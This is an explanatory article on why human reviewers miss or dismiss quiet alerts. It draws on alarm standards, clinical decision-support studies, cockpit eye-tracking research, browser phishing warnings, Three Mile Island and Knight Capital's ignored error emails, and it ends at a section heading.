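# How human reviewers respond to silent, low-salience and data-quality alerts from AI systems

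## What is a quiet alert, and what must happen before anyone acts on it?

Automated systems monitor hospital patients, chemical plants, bank transactions and data streams, and issue an alert when they detect a possible problem. Some alerts sound a horn or block the screen until someone answers. Many others are quiet alerts, which neither make a sound nor interrupt anyone. They appear as an icon, a line in a log, an email, or a note not to trust a certain sensor reading. The value of a quiet alert depends almost entirely on the reviewer, the person expected to look at it and decide what to do.

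*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiet alert built for neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. As each patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the probability that the patient would attempt suicide within 30 days. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the clinician got either a pop-up window or a quiet alert, which was a short line reading "elevated suicide risk score" in the panel that summarises the patient's record. Hovering over the line opened the same window, where the clinician could record a decision to assess the patient. If the clinician didn't hover over it, the visit went ahead as it would have without the alert. Many things can go wrong between the alert appearing and the clinician talking to the patient about suicide, and much of this goes unrecorded.

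### Alarms, alerts, prompts and notices

The most careful vocabulary for this comes from the process industries, such as oil, chemicals and power generation. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes a standard on alarm systems for these industries, ISA-18.2, which closely matches the international standard IEC 62682. *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) quotes the definition of an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". An alarm can therefore be silent, but it must have an operator and a deadline, and many items on control-room screens lack one or both. exida, an industrial safety consultancy, lists some: events recorded for later analysis, messages meant for maintenance technicians, and notes that an automated sequence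 has finished. When plants send all of these to the alarm display, operators cannot find the alarms among them.

In the 2016 edition of the standard, an alert is a notification of an abnormal condition that requires "assessment or action" but does not meet the criteria for an alarm. A prompt needs a timely response but is part of normal operation, as when the system waits for an operator to authorise a step. A notice, called a message in older usage, needs no timely response.

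According to exida, the standard defines an alert but contains no requirements or guidance on handling one. The definition has also changed. An earlier wording, which exida's *To Be an Alarm or Not to Be* quotes, covers a condition that "requires awareness". The IEC version, in the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, covers one that "can require evaluation when time allows". Awareness, evaluation and action are different responses, and nobody can judge whether an alert has worked without knowing which one the designer intended.

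The committee behind the standard set out to fill the gap with a technical report, ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023). The report defines alerts, prompts and notices for operators and people in other roles, and recommends ways to make them effective. According to ISA's summary, it covers how to develop, introduce and review notifications so that they are timely and useful without overloading anyone. The report is advisory. Dunn and Sands explain that a standard sets out what a plant shall or should do, while a technical report describes how to do it. InTech (2022), ISA's magazine, announced that work on a new edition of ISA-18.2 would begin in 2023, but the edition ISA lists is still the one from 2016.

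Flags from predictive models tend to fall into this lightly governed class. ISA's 2012 report on advanced alarm methods excluded model-based prediction from its scope. According to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, such techniques very often do not explicitly notify the operator, and when they do, the notifications "are often alerts and not alarms", either because they are not immediately urgent or because the system cannot treat them as alarms.

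Hospitals and software companies use "alert" more loosely, for any notice of a possible problem, and "quiet alert" uses the word in that sense. A quiet alert may therefore be an alarm by ISA's definition if the condition that triggered it needs a prompt response.

### Delivery, urgency and subject

A quiet alert is not necessarily minor, because "quiet" describes only how the alert reaches someone. How soon that person must respond and what the alert is about are separate properties, and any of the three can change without the others changing.

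Whether an alert is quiet depends partly on how it is delivered. According to OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site for anaesthetists, some medical alarm systems let staff silence the sound permanently and leave the visual signal on. This turns a loud alarm into a quiet one, although the patient's danger and what the device has detected are unchanged. Process plants can instead make an alarm more noticeable. The IEC vocabulary includes a "call-out alarm", which reaches the operator by pager or telephone as well as, or instead of, the console.

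Alarms that sound the same can differ in urgency. A ventilator gives the same disconnection alarm whether its tubing comes loose by accident or staff detach it on purpose to reposition the patient, and in the second case nobody needs to hurry. In the IEC terms that the OPC Foundation reproduces, urgency is separate from sound and is expressed as a priority, which reflects how serious the consequences are and how long the operator has to prevent them. The foundation's own data standard for industrial equipment, OPC UA, does not distinguish alarms from alerts. It provides a scale of priorities, and each site decides which part of the scale counts as an alert.

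An alert can concern the world or the data used to monitor it. For example, a pressure sensor may report its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. A current near the top of that range may mean dangerous pressure in the vessel. A current of 3.8 milliamps is outside the range, so it cannot be a valid reading, and IEC 62682 calls the resulting alarm a "bad-measurement alarm". Both signals can appear on the same screen with the same tone and priority. Hospitals similarly distinguish clinical alarms, which concern the patient, from technical alarms, which concern equipment problems such as a disconnected sensor.

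Quiet alerts cause the most trouble when they concern something serious. At a US Veterans Affairs hospital, for example, a positive cancer screening result is high priority, but it reaches the doctor as one more entry in an electronic inbox.

### From display to follow-through

Six things must happen before such an entry helps a patient. It has to appear where the right person can see it. That person has to notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Someone then has to follow the action through, for example by checking that a booked colonoscopy is performed.

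Researchers on warnings have used a similar sequence for decades. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, start with a source that sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to switch attention to the warning and keep it there long enough to take in the information. Comprehension comes next, then beliefs and attitudes, then motivation, and finally behaviour. A failure at any stage can stop the process. Motivation deserves its own stage because a busy clinician may believe an alert and still decide that it can wait.

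The share of alerts that get through all six steps is the product of the shares that get through each step, counting only the alerts that reached it. If each step passes 90% of the alerts that reach it, about 53% (0.9⁶) get through all six. Nearly half would be lost, even though a manager who inspected any single step would find it working well.

Even the first step can fail without anyone realising. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated the follow-up of positive screening tests at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Houston. The hospital tested stool samples for hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer, and every positive result should have sent an alert to the patient's primary care doctor. Carelessness by doctors seemed the obvious explanation when the team's earlier work found that 40% of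 these alerts had no documented response after two weeks, although all the patients were eligible for a colonoscopy.

Interviews and tracking data pointed to a different cause, a wrong setting in the alert software. Many patients never return their sample cards, so an order for the test often entered the computer only when a card reached the laboratory. If the card did not identify the doctor, a member of the laboratory staff was recorded as the person ordering the test. The software should then have alerted the primary care doctor as well, but because of the wrong setting it alerted only the laboratory. This happened with 117 of the 360 positive results that the team reviewed before the repair. Of those 117, 29.9% had no follow-up within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the rest.

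The hospital corrected the setting on 28 November 2008, and missed follow-up of the laboratory-ordered results immediately fell to 5.4%. For the other results, which had been reaching doctors all along, the rate afterwards was 6.6%, no better than before. The study covered one hospital and was not randomised, but the lack of improvement in the second group makes it unlikely that doctors had become more diligent in general. Much of the missed follow-up that had looked like inattention happened because results were not reaching doctors.

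Delivering an alert to the right inbox is only the first step. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports on focus groups with 44 staff at two Veterans Affairs facilities. Doctors said they received a large volume of alerts unrelated to abnormal results, many of which they considered unnecessary. Some admitted that they did not know the features of the record system that would have helped them manage the alerts.

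A four-word alert can be hard to interpret. In the Vanderbilt clinics, "elevated" meant a predicted risk of a suicide attempt of 2% or more over 30 days. Clinicians who do not know this could assume the risk is much higher, while those who do might wonder whether to raise suicide with a patient whose predicted risk is as low as 2%.

She might also decide, with good reason, that the model is wrong about this patient. Walsh and colleagues recognised that clinicians "might credibly disagree" with the alert and choose not to assess. So an alert that stops at the belief step has not necessarily failed. A reviewer who reads a flag, weighs it and rejects it has done her job, but in the data she can look the same as a reviewer who has not done her job because she never saw the flag.

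### What the usual measures capture

Acknowledgement is the easiest thing to count because the system records when someone clicks on an alert and how long they took. ISA's guidance on monitoring lists operator response times among the figures a plant should track. At best, an acknowledgement shows that someone noticed the alert. A very short response time may come from an attentive operator or from one who clicks without reading. In the Houston system, an alert stayed in the inbox until the doctor acknowledged it or two weeks had passed, so confirming receipt also removed the reminder.

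*Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, an Australian study, covers patients discharged from the emergency department of a 450-bed hospital. In the month before the hospital introduced an electronic system, 1,167 of 1,654 radiology reports (70.6%) had a documented acknowledgement. Two senior emergency physicians then assessed the abnormal reports that nobody had acknowledged. Their review was a sensible way to find lost reports, but neither it nor the count of acknowledgements would reveal a report that a doctor had acknowledged and then forgotten.

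The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without doing what the alert recommends. It gives some evidence of whether users believed an alert and acted on it, but not of why they declined. It is designed for interruptive alerts, which users must answer or dismiss before they can continue. A quiet alert, such as a line in a side panel, requires no response. If the reviewer does nothing, the alert yields no measurement, and a low number of explicit rejections may only mean that few people looked.

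The action rate, the share of alerts followed by the action they call for, comes closer to what matters, but it depends heavily on what counts as the action. Clinicians who saw the pop-up version of the Vanderbilt alert recorded a decision to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 encounters, but reviewers of the medical notes found a documented assessment in only 63 of them. Some of the other assessments may have taken place without a note. Even so, counting decisions gives an action rate nearly twice as high as counting documented assessments. Published failure rates also vary widely. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites studies in which inadequate follow-up ranged from 6.8% of abnormal-result alerts to 62% of abnormal glucose screening tests, and attributes part of the variation to how each study defined follow-up.

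Action rates can also overstate an alert's effect. In Houston, about 70% of patients whose doctors never received the alert still had timely follow-up, presumably because the information got through another way. Without a comparison group, an evaluator would have credited the alert with that follow-up.

The goal is better outcomes, such as earlier diagnoses and prevented deaths, but these events are so rare that outcome data seldom show whether an alert works. Walsh and colleagues recorded no suicide attempts within 30 days under either version of their alert, but their trial was too small to detect a difference. Singh and colleagues found no delayed cancer diagnoses among their patients, even with the faulty setting in place. Most research on quiet alerts therefore relies on intermediate steps, and a reader has to check which step a study measured.

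### Silent testing

A "silent" model is different from a quiet alert. In silent testing, developers run a model on live cases but hide its output from everyone who could act on it. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as other names for the practice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a recent example, in which a British hospital trust first ran an AI system for chest X-rays in "shadow mode", with its findings hidden from radiologists and other clinicians.

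Silent trials are good at catching broken models. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its area under the curve, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients. The team traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After corrections, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. No child's treatment depended on the model in the meantime.

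But silent testing stops before the first step of the chain. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy, but relatively few discussed how people would interact with the system. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (Adelaide University, 2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for these trials, and a later review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also describes the practice as not yet standardised.

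The Vanderbilt team tested its suicide-risk model silently before the trial. From that run, it could estimate that each version of the alert would fire for about 15 patients a week. But it had to guess how many of those alerts clinicians would act on, and in planning the trial it assumed 20% for the pop-up and 5% for the quiet line.

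## Do people notice alerts that make no sound?

Vanderbilt's records cannot show whether a clinician who did not respond to the quiet line had seen it. An eye tracker gives better evidence because it continuously records where a person's eyes are pointing. Aviation researchers have tracked pilots' eyes since at least the 1970s, and cockpits are a good place to study this question because many of their indicators change silently.

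*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as a warning light coming on in the cockpit or another vehicle straying onto the runway. On average, pilots failed to notice 32% of these events. They missed 39% of the events inside the cockpit and 29% of those visible through the window. Many of the events were not alerts, so the average is only a rough guide to how often pilots miss alerts.

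### What makes a change visible

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* explains that the image is coarser towards the edge of vision, with weaker colour and contrast. An amber icon that is obvious when looked at directly may therefore be almost invisible to someone reading text on the other side of the screen.

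People notice movement from further away than colour. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of marking an aircraft on a large display while participants were busy with a supervisory task. Colour, even when animated, drew attention less well than movement. Participants missed some notifications, but none when a pulsating box surrounded the aircraft.

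A moving or brightly coloured signal loses much of this advantage on a screen where other things are moving and bright. In some airliners, a green box appears around the name of the autopilot's current mode whenever the mode changes, but pilots often miss it. Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004) investigated why in a laboratory experiment, which Wickens and colleagues describe. Participants had to notice simulated mode changes while the experimenters varied the clutter on the display, its layout and how strongly the change stood out. The conditions differed in how quickly participants noticed the changes and how many they missed. A designer who tests an icon on an otherwise empty screen will learn little about how visible it is in use.

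Psychologists call the failure to notice a visible change "change blindness", and *Supporting dynamic change detection* distinguishes two causes on busy radar displays. People may never look at the change, which is more likely the further it is from their gaze, or they may look straight at it without registering it. A bigger or better-placed icon can fix the first problem but may not help with the second.

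Expectation also affects what people notice, though not consistently. In the pooled simulator studies, pilots missed half of the first unexpected events outside the window but only 23% of later ones, presumably because the first had put them on guard. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41% of both first and later events. Wickens and colleagues had not expected these two rates to match and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden the effect of expectation.

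People miss more when their task is demanding. Some of the simulators had a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional display of the route that pilots follow like a road. It guides them well and holds their gaze. Pilots missed 55% of the most surprising events outside the window with the display, compared with 33% without it.

### The SEEV model and one small icon

Wickens and several co-authors combined these influences in a model called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. It predicts how people divide their gaze among the areas of a display, roughly as follows, with a separate weight for each term:

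attention to an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience depends mainly on contrast with the background. Effort grows with the distance the eyes must travel. Expectancy reflects how often something changes in an area. Value is the area's relevance to a task multiplied by that task's priority.

Suppose an operator runs a chemical plant from several screens, and a model puts a small amber triangle in the far corner of one of them when a pump behaves oddly. The triangle has little salience if other amber symbols surround it, and looking at the far corner takes extra effort. The triangle appears perhaps once every two months, so the operator has no habit of checking that corner, and expectancy is close to zero. Value may also be low, because the operator's main task is to keep a reaction at the right temperature and the triangle has little bearing on that, even if a broken pump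 would eventually cost the company a lot of money.

The designer can enlarge or move the triangle, but cannot easily raise the operator's expectancy. An alert for a rare event will seldom appear, so the operator will seldom look for it, even though rare events are often the ones that most need an alert.

An extended version, N-SEEV, estimates how often people will miss a particular change by repeatedly simulating an eye moving around the display. The simulated eye makes two fixations (brief stops) a second, and the change counts as missed if the eye has not landed on it within 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. In a simplified calculation, if 2.5% of fixations land on the corner containing a small icon, and the icon doesn't attract the eye, the chance that all 15 land elsewhere is 0.975¹⁵, or about 68%.

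*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions of where pilots would look in a Boeing 747 cockpit and where they did look. For the green-box experiment, the correlations for noticing time and accuracy were above 0.95. Those correlations overstate how well the model predicts, because its developers had adjusted its settings, including the 7.5-second limit, to fit the data from that experiment. When they tested it on six conditions from the pooled simulator studies, the correlation was 0.73. The model is probably more useful for comparing two positions for an icon than for forecasting how many people will miss it.

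### Pilots and the autopilot's mode display

An airliner's autopilot has several modes for holding an altitude or following a descent path. Short labels on the pilot's main display show which modes are active. The autopilot sometimes changes mode without any action by the pilot, and a pilot who overlooks the new label may expect the aircraft to do something it will not.

Randall Mumaw of Boeing, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens tested how closely pilots watch these labels in an experiment described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They used real airline checklists and took instructions from air traffic control while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Three times during the flight, the experimenters displayed a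 label that made no sense at that point, without changing how the aircraft flew.

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent only 2.5% of the time looking at the mode labels. Their glances at the labels lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false label. With three false labels, the 20 pilots had 60 chances in total to spot an error, and they spotted only one.

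The pilots had some excuse, because altitude, speed and heading were all correct, and a pilot who checks what the aircraft is doing has less need to read the autopilot's status. But another trap in the same flight did have consequences. After a change of cruising altitude, the autopilot entered a mode in which it would not start the descent on its own. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four pilots made sure in time that the autopilot was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

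A brighter label would not have helped those nine, because they had looked at it and either did not register which mode it named or did not know how that mode behaves. A smaller study that Sarter reviews had a similar result. Researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well and could report whether some autopilot mode was engaged, but often not which one.

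People may never look at an alert, even if it stays on the screen. In a crew study that Sarter summarises, covering 418 mode changes, pilots looked at the new label within 10 seconds in 47% of cases, between 10 and 20 seconds in another 13%, and never in the remaining 40%. If glances fell at random, the 2.5% of fixations in the simplified calculation would be enough for 95% of people to see a lasting icon within a minute. Pilots instead seem to check a label soon after it changes or ignore it.

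Pilots were more attentive in a NASA simulator study that tracked ten crews. At least one of the two pilots was looking at the mode labels for about 12% of the flight. The pilot assigned to monitor glanced at them every 4.1 seconds on average, and the pilot at the controls every 9.5 seconds. So assigning someone to watch probably helps, although these crews flew different scenarios from those in the 747 study.

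A specific warning can redirect attention as well. In another experiment that Sarter reviews, researchers paused a simulated flight and told 12 Airbus pilots that a malfunction would follow. When the flight resumed with a fuel leak, the pilots turned to the display showing the state of the aircraft's systems and looked less at their usual flight instruments. People who review alerts at work seldom get this kind of warning.

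These results may not carry over to the screens on which people supervise AI systems, because pilots have years of training and a cockpit has a fixed layout. But it seems plausible that someone reviewing a medical image or a bank transaction would focus on the case itself and glance only briefly at the system's small label, as pilots do with the mode display.

### Warnings that block the page

Web browsers allow a more direct comparison, because they can respond to the same danger with a passive warning, which lets the user carry on, or an active one, which blocks the page until the user makes a choice. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested both types of warning on phishing sites, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords.

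The team told participants that the study was about online shopping. Each participant bought cheap goods from Amazon and eBay with a personal credit card, and after each purchase the experimenter sent a fake email with a link to an imitation login page. Of the 60 people who received at least one of these emails, 58 clicked on a link, and what they saw next depended on their browser.

| Warning | Participants | Gave details to a fake site |
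|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning was no better than no warning. It was a small box that took up to five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing, the keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten people in this group missed it at least once, including two who missed it both times.

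Yet poor visibility explains only a minority of the failures. Eight people saw the warning at least once, and seven of them still gave their details to a fake site. Only three of the eight understood that the warning was about fraudulent websites. The box recommended no action, and some users who read it did not know what to do next. Egelman and colleagues concluded that a warning should interrupt the user, but their experiment cannot isolate the effect of interruption because the active warnings also had clearer wording and offered choices. The passive group was also small, and everyone in it already used that browser.

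The two active warnings also performed very differently, although both blocked the page. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they recognised the warning, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for expired security certificates, a much less serious problem. Many users had learned to click past that screen, so they noticed the warning when it blocked the page but didn't believe it. One participant said of such warnings, "Oh, I always ignore those".

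Blocking also protects users even when they don't read or understand the warning. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it, went back to the email, clicked the link and saw the warning again. They repeated this four or five times, then gave up because they thought the website was broken. A confused user who does nothing stays off the dangerous page if the warning is active, but remains on it if the warning is passive.

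Later evidence is more favourable to active warnings than the Internet Explorer result. *Alice in Warningland* analysed more than 25 million displays of security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that secures the connection to a website. The data came from ordinary use, so users were not changing their behaviour for an experimenter. But users had to click through all of these warnings to continue, so the figures don't show how quiet warnings compare.

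### The hallway signs at Massachusetts General Hospital

People may miss an alert even when it uses both sound and text. Kowalczyk (2011) described such a case in the *Boston Globe*. An elderly man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in January 2010. He was on a cardiac monitor whose crisis alarm, the loudest warning, was off. Investigators did not say why. As his heart rate fell over about 20 minutes, lower-level alarms beeped at the central nurses' station and messages scrolled across three hallway signs. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages.

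A nurse who misses the beep may still catch the text on the signs, but how much this helps depends on whether nurses miss the two signals for unrelated reasons. Suppose they miss 20% of beeps and 50% of signs. If the reasons are unrelated, they miss both signals 10% of the time. If the same thing causes both failures, such as a hectic shift or a habit of disregarding the monitors, everyone who misses the beep may also miss the sign, and nurses would then miss both 20% of the time.

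Nurses probably did not respond to the signs for the same reason they did not respond to the beeps. Nurses on the unit told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitised them. The signs showed warnings from the same monitors as the beeps, so a nurse who had stopped responding to those monitors had no new reason to respond to the text. In SEEV terms, the signs also took effort to read, because a nurse had to be in the hallway and look up.

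One death cannot show how often the combination fails, because nobody reports when a nurse glances at a sign and reaches the patient in time. The nurses' recollections are also weaker evidence than eye-tracking data would have been. Some may have heard a beep or seen a sign and forgotten it within minutes, as people do with sounds they hear all day, although the outcome for the patient would have been the same.

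### Would louder alerts be better?

Some cases support the obvious remedy of giving every important alert a sound. In September 2008, the battery in an 87-year-old man's heart monitor ran out at Tobey Hospital in Wareham, Massachusetts. The system made no sound when a battery was running low. A flat line stayed on the screen at the nurses' station for 2 hours and 10 minutes, and no one dealt with it. The man's heart failed while the monitor was not working. The hospital group has since added an audible alarm for weak batteries.

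Audible alarms also fail in many cases. The *Globe* and ECRI, a non-profit that studies medical devices, examined reports of 216 deaths in which there were problems with monitor alarms. In 49 of them, the hospital had said that the monitor gave no warning, but the monitor's internal record showed that it had worked. Often the volume was too low for anyone to hear, in some cases because nurses had turned it down to reduce the noise for themselves and their patients. Engineers from several hospitals described staff who disconnected the speakers or taped over them. Making an alarm louder can therefore lead staff to turn it down or muffle it.

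A sound also has to mean something to the people who hear it. Manufacturers vary pitch and speed to show how serious a problem is, but a nurse at Boston Medical Center told Kowalczyk that her unit's 17 types of alarm, each with its own sound, together became background noise. The Internet Explorer users had the same difficulty with on-screen warnings. People tend to treat a serious warning as trivial when it resembles a trivial one.

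People can fail to respond even to a clear spoken alarm. Mumaw and Billman describe crashes in which disoriented pilots held the aircraft's nose down while the ground-proximity system called out "terrain, terrain", in some cases for as long as 10 seconds. The pilots did not change course and seemed unaware of the warning, so a louder one probably would not have helped.

More forceful alerts may also impair the response itself. In a study that Sarter reviews, 16 airline pilots faced an engine failure just after take-off in a simulator. Those who experienced it as a threat, meaning they felt unable to cope, scanned the instruments more erratically, were worse at ignoring irrelevant things and flew less accurately. A startling alarm might have a similar effect, although these pilots were reacting to a failed engine, not a noise.

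After the death at Massachusetts General, safety experts proposed making it impossible for staff to switch off critical alarms. An industry group led by the manufacturer Philips rejected the idea because caregivers objected. A Philips executive explained that staff must be able to silence some alarms for a while so they can deal with the patient's problem.

Silent alerts can also be disruptive if they are forceful enough. In the air traffic control experiment, participants never missed a notification when concentric circles surrounded the aircraft or when the rest of the display faded, but both designs intruded on their main task. They never missed the pulsating box either, and it did not intrude on the task. It is less certain how well such effects work under pressure. *The effect of dynamic stimuli on attention under different perceptual loads*, published in July 2025, suggests that moving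 signals may use up scarce attention during demanding work and so delay people's reactions.

Instead of making a signal stronger, designers can put it where people already look. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) tested a cockpit display that marked a change of autopilot mode with a silent green border around the affected airspeed, altitude or heading figure, which pilots check anyway. In a trial with 20 participants, the new display improved their awareness of what the aircraft was doing and lowered mental demand.

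## What happens to alerts that are printed, logged or emailed?

The autopilot labels that pilots overlooked were in front of them, but an alert in a log, a printout or an email folder is out of sight until someone looks there. Whether it is noticed depends on whether anyone is responsible for checking, how often that person checks, and how many other entries are waiting. Its colour and position hardly matter until then.

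Suppose a technician opens an error log once every eight hours. An entry that arrives at a random moment waits four hours on average before the log is opened. If 60 other entries are ahead of it and each takes a minute to read, it waits another hour. Checking more often would reduce the first delay, and logging fewer entries would reduce the second. If nobody is assigned to check the log, an entry can wait indefinitely. The same arithmetic applies to flags from an AI system.

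### The alarm printer at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve on the cooling system opened to release pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve was closed, and much of the reactor core overheated.

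The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never dealt with it. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, counted about 750 alarm lights, which the designers had not grouped by function or ranked by priority. The lights were of no real use to the operators during the first 150 minutes of the accident.

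A wall of lit windows shows which alarms are active but not which came first, and the order helps in tracing a cause. A printout could have supplied that order. The control room had a computer printer that recorded alarms, but according to the commission, it ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing information that the operators could have used.

A printer can fall behind quickly. If it takes four seconds to print each alarm, and 100 alarms arrive at a steady rate over two minutes, it prints 30 in that time and leaves 70 in the queue. Those take another 4 minutes and 40 seconds even if no more alarms arrive, so the last one is printed 6 minutes and 40 seconds after the alarms began. The printer works through the queue in order, so a vital alarm gets no priority.

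The operators at Three Mile Island made a crucial mistake sooner than that. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and forced water into the reactor. At 4 minutes and 38 seconds, the operators started to cut the flow because they thought, from the water level in one tank, that the system was too full. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. When they started to cut the flow, the printer in the example would have been printing an alarm from about 84 seconds into the accident, before the emergency pumps had started.

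The first hundred alarms alone cannot explain a delay of more than an hour. At four seconds a line, a printer that is an hour behind has 900 lines waiting. If the real printer was about that slow, new entries must have kept arriving long after the initial burst, faster than it could print them.

A faster printer probably would not have saved the reactor. Malone and colleagues traced the operators' errors mainly to other causes. A light on the panel went out when the control system sent the relief valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. No instrument showed the water level in the core. The operators' training had taught them to fear overfilling the system and had not prepared them for a leak that made the water level in the pressurizer rise.

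The operators also misread clues that reached them on time. The pipe from the relief valve was at about 280°F, some 60 degrees hotter than the pipes from the neighbouring safety valves. But the relief valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so they were used to high readings there. More printed information would not necessarily have changed their minds, but a current printout might have been more useful to people who arrived later. Malone and colleagues observed that staff new to the problem reached several of the important conclusions, including that the valve was open.

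Printouts are a good place for some information. Malone and colleagues compared Three Mile Island's control room with two others from the same period, at the Calvert Cliffs and Oconee plants. Three Mile Island's designers had tried to give the operator as much information as possible. Designers at the other two plants had moved some information to computer printouts, and their operators appeared to have much less to look at. Moving data to a printout is sensible if nobody needs it within minutes, but it is a poor choice for alarms that operators need while they are still working out what has gone wrong.

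### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Emailed alerts can go unanswered even though they arrive almost at once. Knight Capital, a New Jersey stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On the morning of 1 August that year, the firm lost more than $460 million when a software fault caused 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading. Its computers had been emailing staff about the fault for an hour and a half before the market opened.

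The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was preparing to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and had written new code for its router, the software that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

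A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked. On the eighth server, the flag therefore started Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares, and had not retested the function. Nothing now stopped the server when an order was filled, and the router made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

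The emails came from a separate batch of orders that customers had marked for trading before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight staff emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them that morning.

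Staff did not use the emails after 9:30 either, when they were searching for the cause, although the emails would at least have given them the name of the function to look for, Power Peg. Senior staff could see an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or generate alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, much as the printer at Three Mile Island did when alarms were frequent. Trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. That left Power Peg on all eight, and the losses grew faster.

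Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) described the emails as an opportunity to identify and fix the problem before the market opened. In its order, the SEC said that a procedure for including the messages in Knight's routine monitoring could have prevented the losses.

### Did the emails look like a warning at the time?

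*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, an essay on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap by someone who works in web operations, argues against concluding that Knight's staff received 97 clear warnings and were careless. The SEC's job, it points out, was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, which is different from explaining why people acted as they did. Saying what staff failed to do describes events that never happened. An explanation has to start from what they knew, what else needed their attention, and why their choices made sense to them.

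The essay also asks whether the account would read differently if Knight had sent one email, or 10,000, instead of 97. The SEC's order does not describe who was on the mailing list or why Knight emailed these messages instead of paging someone. Engineers everywhere receive automated messages that they take for normal noise, and Kitchen Soap argues that missed warning signs can be found after any outage.

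This is a good objection to blaming individuals. To judge whether the emails stood out, one would need to know how many arrived on an ordinary morning, and the SEC didn't give that figure. If the usual number was three, 97 should have caught someone's eye, but nobody could have been expected to notice 97 more on top of 2,000.

The wording of the emails may be better evidence than their count. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so an error naming it was probably unusual, and a simple program that flagged new error messages might have caught it. But "Power Peg disabled" is not an alarming phrase. Anyone who remembered that Knight had retired the function would expect it to be disabled, and could reasonably have moved on to the next email.

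The more basic problem remains that reading the emails was not part of anyone's routine, whether or not they looked important. If staff had good reason to treat them as noise, sending more of them or telling people to be more careful would not have helped. Knight would have had to decide which messages mattered and who had to respond.

### Abnormal test results in doctors' inboxes

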